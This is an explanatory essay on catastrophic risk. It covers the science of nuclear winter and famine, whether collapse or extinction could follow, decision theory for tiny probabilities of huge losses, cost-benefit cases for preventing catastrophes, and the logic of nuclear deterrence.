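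Cerf's argument may show that governments should reduce the risk, but it is little help when a measure reduces one danger and increases another. Baum's example is keeping missiles ready to launch at short notice, which may discourage a deliberate attack but makes a mistaken launch more likely. The right policy therefore depends on the relative size of the two risks.

The Carnegie workshops suggest that forecasting can sometimes help with such choices even when people disagree about the overall risk. Kwong and her colleagues calculated how much a small reduction in the chance of each step would lower each participant's estimate of the chance of all-out war. The rankings were fairly consistent across the three workshops. The most valuable steps to block came after the first use of nuclear weapons, but participants struggled to think of practical ways to do so. An earlier step, in which an adversary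 puts its nuclear forces on alert, looked more promising. On average, participants gave a 40–45% chance that such an alert, if it happened, would come before another 100 people had died. Governments have experience of these alerts from real crises, so they have more to draw on than when they plan for the days after a nuclear attack.

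## Could a nuclear war end civilisation or the human species?

The explosions in a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people. Smoke from burning cities might then block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world and starve billions more. If a war killed five billion people today, more than three billion would still be alive. Such a war would not necessarily destroy civilisation, which would mean ending industry, trade and organised government everywhere. Even if civilisation did collapse, humans would not necessarily go extinct.

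### Where the idea of nuclear winter came from

Before smoke was proposed as a route from nuclear war to extinction, and after the early worry about igniting the atmosphere, people feared that fallout would poison the whole planet, as in Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, and that explosions would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light (Scouras, 2019, *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*). Fallout turned out to be too limited in area and duration to kill everyone. Ozone loss would still do harm. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates more than 75,000 extra skin-cancer deaths in some scenarios, though famine could kill far more people.

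In 1983 Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan published the study that gave nuclear winter its name, known as TTAPS after their initials. They calculated that smoke from burning cities could darken much of the Northern Hemisphere and lower temperatures by tens of degrees. According to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), the world then had about 70,000 nuclear weapons, far more than it had military targets, so an all-out war would almost certainly have included attacks on cities. Sagan announced the results in *Parade* magazine about a month before the paper appeared, and wrote that nobody could exclude human extinction.

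The TTAPS model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no oceans to keep the land warm. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, which some people called "nuclear autumn". More recent models have again produced severe and lasting cooling when enough soot reaches the upper atmosphere.

### From explosions to cooling

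The amount of soot depends first on the targets. Cities contain far more flammable material than missile fields, and nobody can predict how many cities leaders would attack. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study ordered by the US Congress, proposes four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The committee assumed countries would fire about half their weapons and keep the rest in reserve, whereas some earlier studies assumed they would fire them all.

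The flash from a nuclear explosion can set fire to things kilometres away. The blast wave then blows out some of the flames but starts new fires in the wreckage. If there is plenty of fuel and little wind, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a single huge fire whose rising hot air carries smoke very high. In a stronger wind they are more likely to become a conflagration, a moving front of fire whose smoke stays much lower. The Hiroshima bomb caused a firestorm, but the Nagasaki bomb did not. Building materials have changed since 1945, and the committee found that scientists know little about how much fuel modern cities contain or how rubble burns.

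The height of the smoke matters because rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere, while soot in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight can also lift soot after the fire is out, because the black particles absorb heat, warm the air around them and rise with it. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock et al., 2007) relied partly on this process to calculate that a war with only 100 Hiroshima-size bombs would cool the Earth for years.

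Wildfires have confirmed that sunlight can lift smoke in this way. *The 2019/20 Australian wildfires generated a persistent smoke-charged vortex* (2020) traces one patch of smoke that rose to 35 km in about three months. But the largest recent wildfires supplied at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest of the usual nuclear winter scenarios involves 5 million tonnes, 250 times as much. Seitz (2019), a critic of the theory, adds in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere* that fires rarely push smoke into the stratosphere in the first place, whereas TTAPS assumed they normally would.

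Scientists understand the next step, from soot to cooling, much better. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, reports on a University of Exeter simulation of a nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the simulation, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1°C on average in the first year, and parts of Russia cooled by up to 5°C. The climate took about six years to recover. But the Exeter team assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot had reached the stratosphere, so their work cannot show whether a war would send that much soot there.

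### Why researchers disagree about the soot

Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, tested that assumption at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They simulated the fires from the war Robock had studied, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton bombs. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, close to the usual 5 million, but almost all of it stayed below about 12 km, where the weather removes it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

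*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two groups and traces their different conclusions to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. The crucial assumption is that burning cities would produce firestorms strong enough to lift most of their soot above the weather. The climate models contribute less to the disagreement, since Reisner's team got much the same cooling as earlier studies when they placed 5 million tonnes of soot between 9 and 13 km up.

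Robock and his colleagues objected that Reisner's team had simulated a fire in an area around a country club in Atlanta, which has less to burn than a dense city centre. They also thought the simulated wind was too strong and the 40 minutes of simulated fire too short. Finally, the simulation left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which can push smoke much higher.

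In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner's team agreed that their simulated fire had not become a firestorm and that the effect of condensation needed more research. They answered that the simulated wind was only 2.4 metres per second, too light to prevent a firestorm, and that most of the soot that can rise high does so early. They also argued that firestorms are unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most of the buildings are concrete. Even in further simulations with much more fuel, only about 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere.

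The missing moisture is the most serious of these objections, and adding fuel to a dry simulation does not answer it. In 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps concluded that dry simulations should not be used to study how high the smoke from a firestorm rises.

Whether a nuclear war cools the Earth also depends on how much fuel the fires burn. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020), a study from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found both outcomes using the same pair of models. There was no global cooling when the fires burned 10 kg of fuel per square metre. At 160 kg per square metre, in a hundred simultaneous firestorms like those of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and the Earth cooled. The effect lasted about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies.

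A war between India and Pakistan therefore might or might not cause a nuclear winter. Reisner's result is less reassuring about a war between the United States and Russia, which could produce a hundred firestorms even if most of the cities attacked did not have one.

The National Academies committee did not settle the dispute. It did no modelling of its own, left out fallout, and did not say what each of its four war scenarios would do to the climate. It concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well, but know much less about which targets would be chosen, how fires would behave, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. It recommended running several models on the same scenarios, testing a range of smoke heights instead of assuming one, and mapping the fuel in cities. *COMBUST* (2025) provides such a map for buildings in the United States, but resolving the argument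 over a war between India and Pakistan would require similar data for their cities.

### From cooling to famine

The best-known estimates of famine deaths come from a 2022 paper by Lili Xia and nine colleagues, including Robock and Toon. They started with six amounts of soot already in the stratosphere and used models of climate, crops and fisheries to calculate how much food each country would have in the second year after the war. The table gives five of their scenarios, and its last column gives the number of people who would starve because they had no food.

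| War | Warheads used on cities | Soot (million tonnes) | Deaths from explosions | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
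| United States and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

World crop production falls by 7% over the first five years with 5 million tonnes of soot, by up to 50% with 47 million tonnes, and by about 90% with 150 million. In the largest war, farmland cools by almost 15°C at worst. That war is closer to a worst case than to a typical nuclear war, because it involves more than twice as many warheads as the National Academies' largest scenario and all of them hit cities.

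The number of deaths also depends heavily on what governments do. Xia and her colleagues assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country gives as many people as possible just enough to survive and the rest nothing. They found that stopping trade alone would leave about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food from their own country, even with no war and normal harvests. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war, where the extra grain from livestock feed makes up for some of the loss.

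If people instead ate all the grain grown for animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. That much cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but the estimate of 2.5 billion deaths still depends partly on assumptions about how people and governments would respond. In the largest war, no way of sharing food would feed everyone, because the world's food supply would fall by about three-quarters.

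The study leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination and the effect of ultraviolet light on crops, all of which would make the famine worse. It also leaves out changes that could save lives, such as planting hardier crops or growing food that needs little sunlight. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* explores whether people could live on a balanced diet of such foods after the largest war, but doing so would depend on how much industry and trade survived.

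### Could civilisation collapse?

Civilisation could break down even in places that largely escaped the war and the cold. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* argues that modern systems for food, water, energy, trade and finance are so closely linked, and have so little in reserve, that even a limited nuclear war could cause a chain of failures far from the explosions. These failures would overwhelm governments when people most needed them.

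Scouras's survey explains why it is hard to say how likely a nuclear war is to end civilisation or the human species. The United States spent billions of dollars studying nuclear weapons, but mainly to learn how well they destroy military targets. Scientists therefore understand blast and ground shock well, fire and fallout less well, and the failure of power, water and banking systems hardly at all. A high-altitude test in 1962 produced an unexpectedly strong electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electrical equipment. A treaty banned such tests the following year, and nobody knows whether a pulse would disable a country's entire grid. Scouras concludes that researchers can estimate only the minimum harm from a nuclear war, and that the true harm could be much greater.

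A worldwide collapse would require organised society to fail almost everywhere. In Xia's largest scenario, Australia can still feed its people because its wheat harvest holds up, and New Zealand suffers less than most countries. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines how New Zealand could feed itself if its trade stopped completely. Both countries would still lose many imported fuels, medicines and machine parts, and might have to take in large numbers of refugees. It is easy to imagine the largest war causing collapse across most of the Northern Hemisphere, but much harder to predict whether every country would collapse.

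### Why extinction is less likely

Most writers on existential risk think that nuclear war alone is unlikely to cause extinction. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 risk for the century covers unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. Extinction would require every group of survivors to die out, including those in the least affected countries. Even in Xia's largest scenario, about a fifth of the population still has food. If war and famine killed 99.9% of people alive today, about 8 million would remain, which is within the range of estimates for the world population when farming began. Most of the cooling would pass within about a decade.

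In CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), the announcement of his upcoming talk at Stanford, Toon suggests that deaths from environmental damage and social breakdown after a nuclear war could approach the population of the planet. He points out that an asteroid impact 66 million years ago caused similar but more extreme changes and wiped out about 75% of known species. The species that survived had no farms, fuel or tools.

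Scouras says that there is "no credible scenario" in which nobody survives to repopulate the Earth. That is hard to reconcile with his view that the harm could be much greater than anyone can calculate. His evidence supports a very low probability of extinction, but not zero.

### Could a collapse be permanent?

A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if humanity never recovers. In 2002 Bostrom suggested that survivors might be unable to rebuild an industrial society because people have already used up the coal, oil and metal ores that were easiest to reach, though he acknowledged that surviving knowledge could make rebuilding easier. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill thought that humanity would probably recover even after losing 99% of its population, but he too worried about the supply of coal.

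The case for recovery is fairly strong. Survivors would have books, productive crops and huge quantities of refined metal in ruined cities, none of which the first farmers had. But there has never been a worldwide industrial collapse, and societies that recovered from local disasters could often get help from their neighbours.

Nuclear war could also make a later existential catastrophe from another cause more likely, which would make it what Ord calls an "existential risk factor". A weakened society might not survive a later pandemic, and hostile governments might race to build engineered pathogens or other new weapons. This indirect danger could be larger than the direct one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a large nuclear war this century, and that such a war would raise the chance of a later existential catastrophe by five percentage points. The indirect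 effect would then add 0.5 percentage points to the total risk, five times Ord's figure for nuclear war itself.

A war might also reduce the danger by delaying dangerous technologies for decades or frightening governments into controlling them. Scouras mentions a similar possibility, that a limited nuclear attack might strengthen the taboo against using nuclear weapons, though he adds that nobody seriously recommends one. A war seems more likely to increase the danger, because the survivors would be poorer and would have more reason to distrust one another.

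## How much should a very small chance of extinction count in a decision?

Suppose a new technology has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected death toll is 8,000 (8 billion × 1/1,000,000), so anyone who goes by expected value should try as hard to prevent it as to prevent a disaster that is certain to kill 8,000 people. Many people would be horrified by the certain disaster but barely worried about the unlikely one.

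### Adding future generations

The figure of 8,000 leaves out everyone who would never be born if humanity went extinct. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom made a deliberately cautious estimate of how many people that could be. He assumed that humanity stays on Earth for another billion years with a population of one billion. If each person lives for a hundred years, that makes 10^16 future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, would then save 100 million lives in expectation, compared with 80 if only people alive today count.

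Bostrom turned this reasoning into a rule of thumb called "maxipok". According to Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, the rule is that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Someone who gives possible future lives less weight than Bostrom does still has to account for the 8,000.

Price defends a more modest principle, which he calls "big bang, low bar": the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In expected-value terms, this probability threshold falls in proportion to the harm. Someone who ignores a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death should, by the same standard, ignore a chance of eight billion deaths only if it is below 1 in 8 trillion.

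Price argues that when the stakes are this high, people who dismiss a danger bear a heavier burden of proof. Emergency doctors admit many patients who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is much worse than a false alarm. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of extinction from AI as fearmongering. He argued that the editors would have needed to be nearly certain that the danger wasn't real, and that they could not have been. He did not claim to know that it was real.

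Price suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. The comparison is loose because it is unclear what counts as one "flight" of an AI system. His principle is more useful for deciding which dangers to investigate than for deciding how much to spend on them.

### Pascal's mugging

If the probability needed to justify action keeps falling as the stakes rise, people can exploit this by making extravagant claims. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable tomorrow. You think there is a one in a quadrillion (10^15) chance that he is telling the truth. He then promises a reward worth 10^18 times as much as the wallet, so the expected reward is worth a thousand times as much as the wallet. However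 low you think the odds are, he can name a reward big enough to outweigh them. Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean letting tiny chances of vast stakes govern decisions.

A natural reply is that bigger promises deserve less belief. If your confidence falls faster than the promised reward grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. That seems right for a stranger who can name any number he likes, but the rules of probability don't guarantee it for every danger.

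Price's more practical reply is to consider the expertise of the people raising the alarm. He adds that the objection hardly applies to AI, because worried researchers give probabilities that are far from tiny. That is a good answer for a government deciding whether to take the danger seriously. But an individual donor also has to consider the chance that her own gift will prevent the disaster, which could be tiny even if the total risk is high.

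Ignoring all tiny chances has problems too. If a million donors could each reduce the risk of extinction by one in a billion, together they would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, but none of them would give if they all ignored chances that small.

### The devil's offer

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any theory that avoids fanaticism has some other implication that seems wrong. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. That looks like an excellent trade, and he keeps offering more on the same terms. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, so its owner will almost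 certainly die that night.

Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every trade "reckless", because she would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough reward. They call someone "timid" if she refuses at some point, even though the next reward could be as large as she likes and the probability would hardly fall. The only other alternative is to deny that "better than" is transitive, and say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

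The proof is short. If a theory is not timid, some larger reward can always make up for a slight fall in probability. Repeating this trade brings the probability as close to zero as we like. If "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than the original certain reward, so the theory is reckless. The proof does not assume that gambles should be ranked by expected value, so rejecting expected value is not enough to avoid the conclusion.

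One way to be timid is to cap how much value there can be. But if wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago, the universe's total value might already be close to the cap, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people would then add almost no value.

Another way is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. This makes the answer depend on how finely someone describes the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years can also be described as countless slightly different lives, each with a negligible probability, and ignoring them all would make the chance worthless. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which gives almost no weight to the extreme ends of the range, but it is still timid.

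Timidity means refusing, at some point, to give up a small amount of probability for a much larger payoff. An example shows why this is hard to accept. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of working, and saves 1,000 people if it does. An engineer can adjust it so that, when it works, it saves 10,000 people 99 times out of 100 and 999 people otherwise. That looks like a clear improvement. Each further adjustment multiplies the larger number by ten and reduces the smaller by one. After a thousand adjustments, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who prefers the original machine must deny that at least one of the thousand adjustments was an improvement.

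Recklessness is no easier to accept. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good. Even someone who thinks a reckless theory has only a slight chance of being true will act recklessly if she uses expected value to handle that doubt.

The dilemma is most serious for arguments based on an unlimited number of future people. If only the present population counts, the loss cannot exceed eight billion lives, so nobody can make a tiny probability more important by assuming a larger loss.

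### Does continuing danger cap the benefit?

Bostrom's 10^16 lives require humanity to survive the present danger and every later one for a billion years. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that such figures obscure how much safer the future would have to be. To have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need an extinction risk of no more than about two in a million per century. That is about 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% risk that several writers give for this century.

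In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what happens if the danger never falls, using a model he takes from Ord. Every century of human life has the same value *v*, the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, and a century counts only if humanity survives it. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk of extinction, *r*, is 20% in every century, the expected value of humanity's future is four centuries of human life. Surviving this century secures this century and an expected four after it, five in total. Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so it is worth half a century of human life (0.1 × 5).

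If *r* is only 2%, surviving this century secures an expected 50 centuries, but halving the risk raises the chance of survival by just one percentage point, so the benefit is again half a century (0.01 × 50). Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century at either level of risk. In Bostrom's cautious scenario, with a constant risk of 20%, reducing this century's risk by 10^−8 would save about 50 lives in expectation, rather than 100 million.

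The cap is higher if later centuries are better or more populous, but a high risk still lowers it. If the value of a century grows with the square of its distance from the present, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century at a risk of 20% per century, and almost 50,000 times as much at 0.2%. People who believe the danger is very high therefore have less reason to expect an astronomical benefit from reducing it, unless they also think the danger will fall.

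Many of them do think so. On this view, humanity is in a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous technologies but has not yet learned to control them. The table shows Thorstad's figures for the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, if the risk is 20% per century during that period and much lower afterwards. The unit is the value of one century of human life.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
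|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same danger every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive the weekend. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, and might do better to enjoy the time he has.

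Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. He thinks the hope that humanity will become wiser is too vague to justify expecting such a large fall in risk. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, but Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most of the risks people fear come from technology. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by helping people control other risks.

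But Thorstad's opponents don't need to be confident that the risk will fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it drops from 20% to 0.01% per century after this one, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20% forever. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 20 centuries, 200 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay high. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes Nick Beckstead's related view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad's model is correct given its assumptions, but it doesn't justify certainty that the risk will stay high.

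Thorstad's criticism still greatly changes practical estimates. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie calculated the benefit of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1%. In one of their three models, each year of life saved cost $18–50. Thorstad adds a constant 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes, which raises the cost to $7,100–20,000. If the spending reduces the biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to $35,000–100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

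### Precaution and the worst case

All these calculations depend on probabilities, which for some dangers are little more than guesses. The legal scholar Daniel Farber warns that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works poorly in such cases, but that leaving out a possible catastrophe because nobody can measure its probability could seriously distort the result. Several decision rules are meant to address this by giving more weight to the worst outcomes.

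The strongest version of the precautionary principle requires regulating an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objected that this rule is paralysing because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A regulator who applied the rule consistently would have to forbid every option.

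For example, a system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids this century at one in a million. If building a deflection system created even a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone would misuse it to cause such a catastrophe, the system would be ten times as dangerous as the asteroids.

In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) later defended a narrower rule, that it makes sense to take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. His first two reasons are that people sometimes underestimate the expected harm from catastrophes, and that politicians tend to delay when they must pay for a precaution now but its benefits will come much later. Someone who believes in expected value can accept both as reasons to correct for known biases. His third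 reason is that nobody may be able to assign probabilities to the outcomes.

The narrower rule is most useful when a precaution is affordable and creates no comparable danger. If a government applied it to every imaginable catastrophe, it would again face contradictory demands. It would have to ban research on dangerous viruses because one might escape, and also require that research because a pandemic might arrive before anyone had a vaccine.

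Under a stricter rule, maximin, people choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Suppose one policy will certainly kill 1,000 people, while another has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing 1,001 and will otherwise kill nobody. Maximin requires the first policy. Someone following this rule could never cross a road to buy food if starving at home seemed even slightly better than being hit by a car. Maximin also cannot be used to rank options that all carry some chance of extinction, because their worst outcomes are equally bad.

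Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) rejects the maximin rule for most regulation, on the grounds that it is likely to reduce well-being, but accepts it in some circumstances. One is when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis may then support the same choice. In his earlier book *Laws of Fear*, he finds maximin most appealing when the possible outcomes are extremely bad and scientists cannot assign probabilities to them.

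Complete ignorance of this kind is rare. Most people who cannot give a precise probability of nuclear war would still call it more likely than a collider destroying the Earth, and maximin does not use even that rough comparison. How to decide when evidence is very thin is still an unsolved problem. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, described his concluding paragraphs as a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

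### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman, writing about climate change, published what he called a dismal theorem, which shows how a fat tail can make expected loss unbounded. A made-up example shows the basic idea. Suppose a disaster costing $1 billion has a 1 in 10 chance, and each tenfold increase in cost makes a disaster five times less likely. The $1 billion disaster adds $100 million to the expected loss, a $10 billion disaster adds $200 million, and a $100 billion disaster adds $400 million. The amounts keep doubling, so the total has no limit. If each tenfold increase made disasters twenty times less likely, the amounts would halve instead, and the total would approach $200 million.

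Weitzman showed that limited data alone can produce such a tail. Suppose *y*, the logarithm of future consumption, follows a bell curve. In a standard economic model, one extra unit of consumption is worth *e*^(−η*y*), where η measures how much more a unit matters to the poor than to the rich. This value rises exponentially as *y* falls, but the bell curve's tail shrinks faster, so its average is finite.

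That changes if economists have to estimate the width of the bell curve from a limited number of observations. The true curve might be wider than their estimate, and allowing for this gives *y* a fatter tail, which shrinks only as a power of the distance from the centre. This tail shrinks more slowly than an exponential grows, so the expected value of one extra unit of future consumption becomes infinite. Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost everything they have to secure a little for the future.

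The theorem matters when much of the expected loss comes from outcomes with almost no evidence about them. It is a poor guide to spending, because several dangers may have fat tails, and the theorem would justify spending all of the world's income on each. The economist William Nordhaus objected that the infinite expected loss depends on special assumptions, including that the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If extinction counts as a very large but finite loss, the expected loss is finite too. Weitzman accepted that the loss needed some limit, but the answer can then depend heavily on where an analyst sets it.

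### The case from present lives alone

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these disputes by using the method American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe over the next century, based on Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics and his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war. If the risk is the same in every decade, the chance is about 1.85% over the next ten years. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe during that time, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

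In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, taking American land-based missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.

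To compare lives with dollars, agencies use the "value of a statistical life", which they estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the programme's benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit arrives after ten years and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of that goes to Americans already alive, so the programme is worth its cost even if future people are not counted.

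The weakest figure is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying that the programme would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 worlds that fit our present evidence, but this is only a judgement. On their cautious assumptions, the programme fails the test if it reduces the risk by less than about 0.06 points. They also assume that any full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people, which is close to the worst case in the famine studies. If the total risk per decade were a tenth of their estimate, the programme would have to remove more than half of it to achieve the 0.1-point reduction.

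The case for the pandemic measures is firmer and doesn't depend on an estimate of the chance of extinction. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Reducing the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect the measures to cost. Pandemics that bad have happened about once a century, so the measures would have to reduce the risk by about a fifth.

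Shulman and Thornley think that arguments based on distant generations would justify too much. A government that fully accepted these arguments might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave, for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction, and voters would not tolerate this. Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that governments could also fund projects such as refuges when citizens are willing to pay for them out of concern for the future.

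A defender of the longer view can reply that caring about future generations does not require unlimited sacrifice, since people can give weight to their descendants' interests without letting them override everyone else's. But the narrower method has the advantage that its answers stay in proportion. At $7 million per life, removing a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be worth about $2.3 billion to the United States, and removing a one-in-a-trillion chance about $2,300.

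## How is a threat supposed to prevent a catastrophe, and can it be rational to make one?

A government that fears nuclear war cannot remove the danger alone, because other states would keep their weapons. The nuclear states have mostly relied on deterrence instead, threatening any attacker with harm greater than anything it could gain by attacking.

### What a deterrent needs

*Winter-Safe Deterrence* (Baum, 2015) reduces deterrence to one sentence: "If you do X, then I will do Y." For this threat to work, the defender must be able to identify the actor it wants to stop, and that actor must value something the defender can destroy. An anonymous terrorist who expects to die meets neither requirement. The actor must also know which act will bring punishment (the red line). The defender must be able to inflict the punishment, and the actor must believe that it would. Finally, the actor must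 expect to avoid the punishment by holding back.

Baum adds that a deterrent fails if the other side doesn't know about it or, once it knows, can protect itself. American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence* points out that both sides must also act rationally and believe that the other will.

Deterrence is usually easier than compellence, which means using a threat to make someone do something. *Credible Commitments* explains that a deterrent threat can work like a tripwire, with no time limit and nothing for the defender to do until the other side crosses it. A state that wants to compel North Korea to dismantle its nuclear programme, however, has to set a deadline and check whether it has complied.

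A simple inequality shows how the conditions fit together. Let *G* be what an attacker gains if nobody retaliates, *C* what it loses if somebody does, *p* the chance it gives to retaliation, and *S* the value it puts on doing nothing. Attacking looks worthwhile if

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pC* > *S*.

Suppose an attacker values conquest at 10, retaliation at −1,000 and doing nothing at 0 (*S* = 0). A 1% chance of retaliation is then enough to stop the attack. Now suppose the attacker expects its enemy to strike eventually whatever it does, so that *S* is −500. It will attack unless it thinks retaliation is at least 50% likely. The threat is the same, but the attacker now has no assurance that restraint will keep it safe.

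### Why vulnerable weapons are dangerous

An arsenal deters a nuclear attack only if enough of it would survive the attack to retaliate. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability, and countries usually get it by hiding missiles in submarines. When each side could destroy the other even after being attacked, the situation is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought that deterring the Soviet Union required the ability to kill roughly a quarter of its population and destroy half of its industry.

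Weapons that an enemy can destroy on the ground have the opposite effect. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an incoming warhead has an 80% chance of destroying the silo it targets. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires all its missiles will destroy about 80 of the enemy's and have none left. If each missile carries ten, the country can aim two warheads at every enemy silo by firing 20 missiles, which will destroy about 96 silos and leave it with 80 missiles.

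The four surviving missiles could still hit forty cities, so the attacker would also need a missile defence, or confidence that the victim would not fire. A system that protects cities can therefore alarm an enemy who has no plans to attack them. A country with vulnerable missiles also has a reason to launch them as soon as it sees signs of an attack, which makes false alarms more dangerous.

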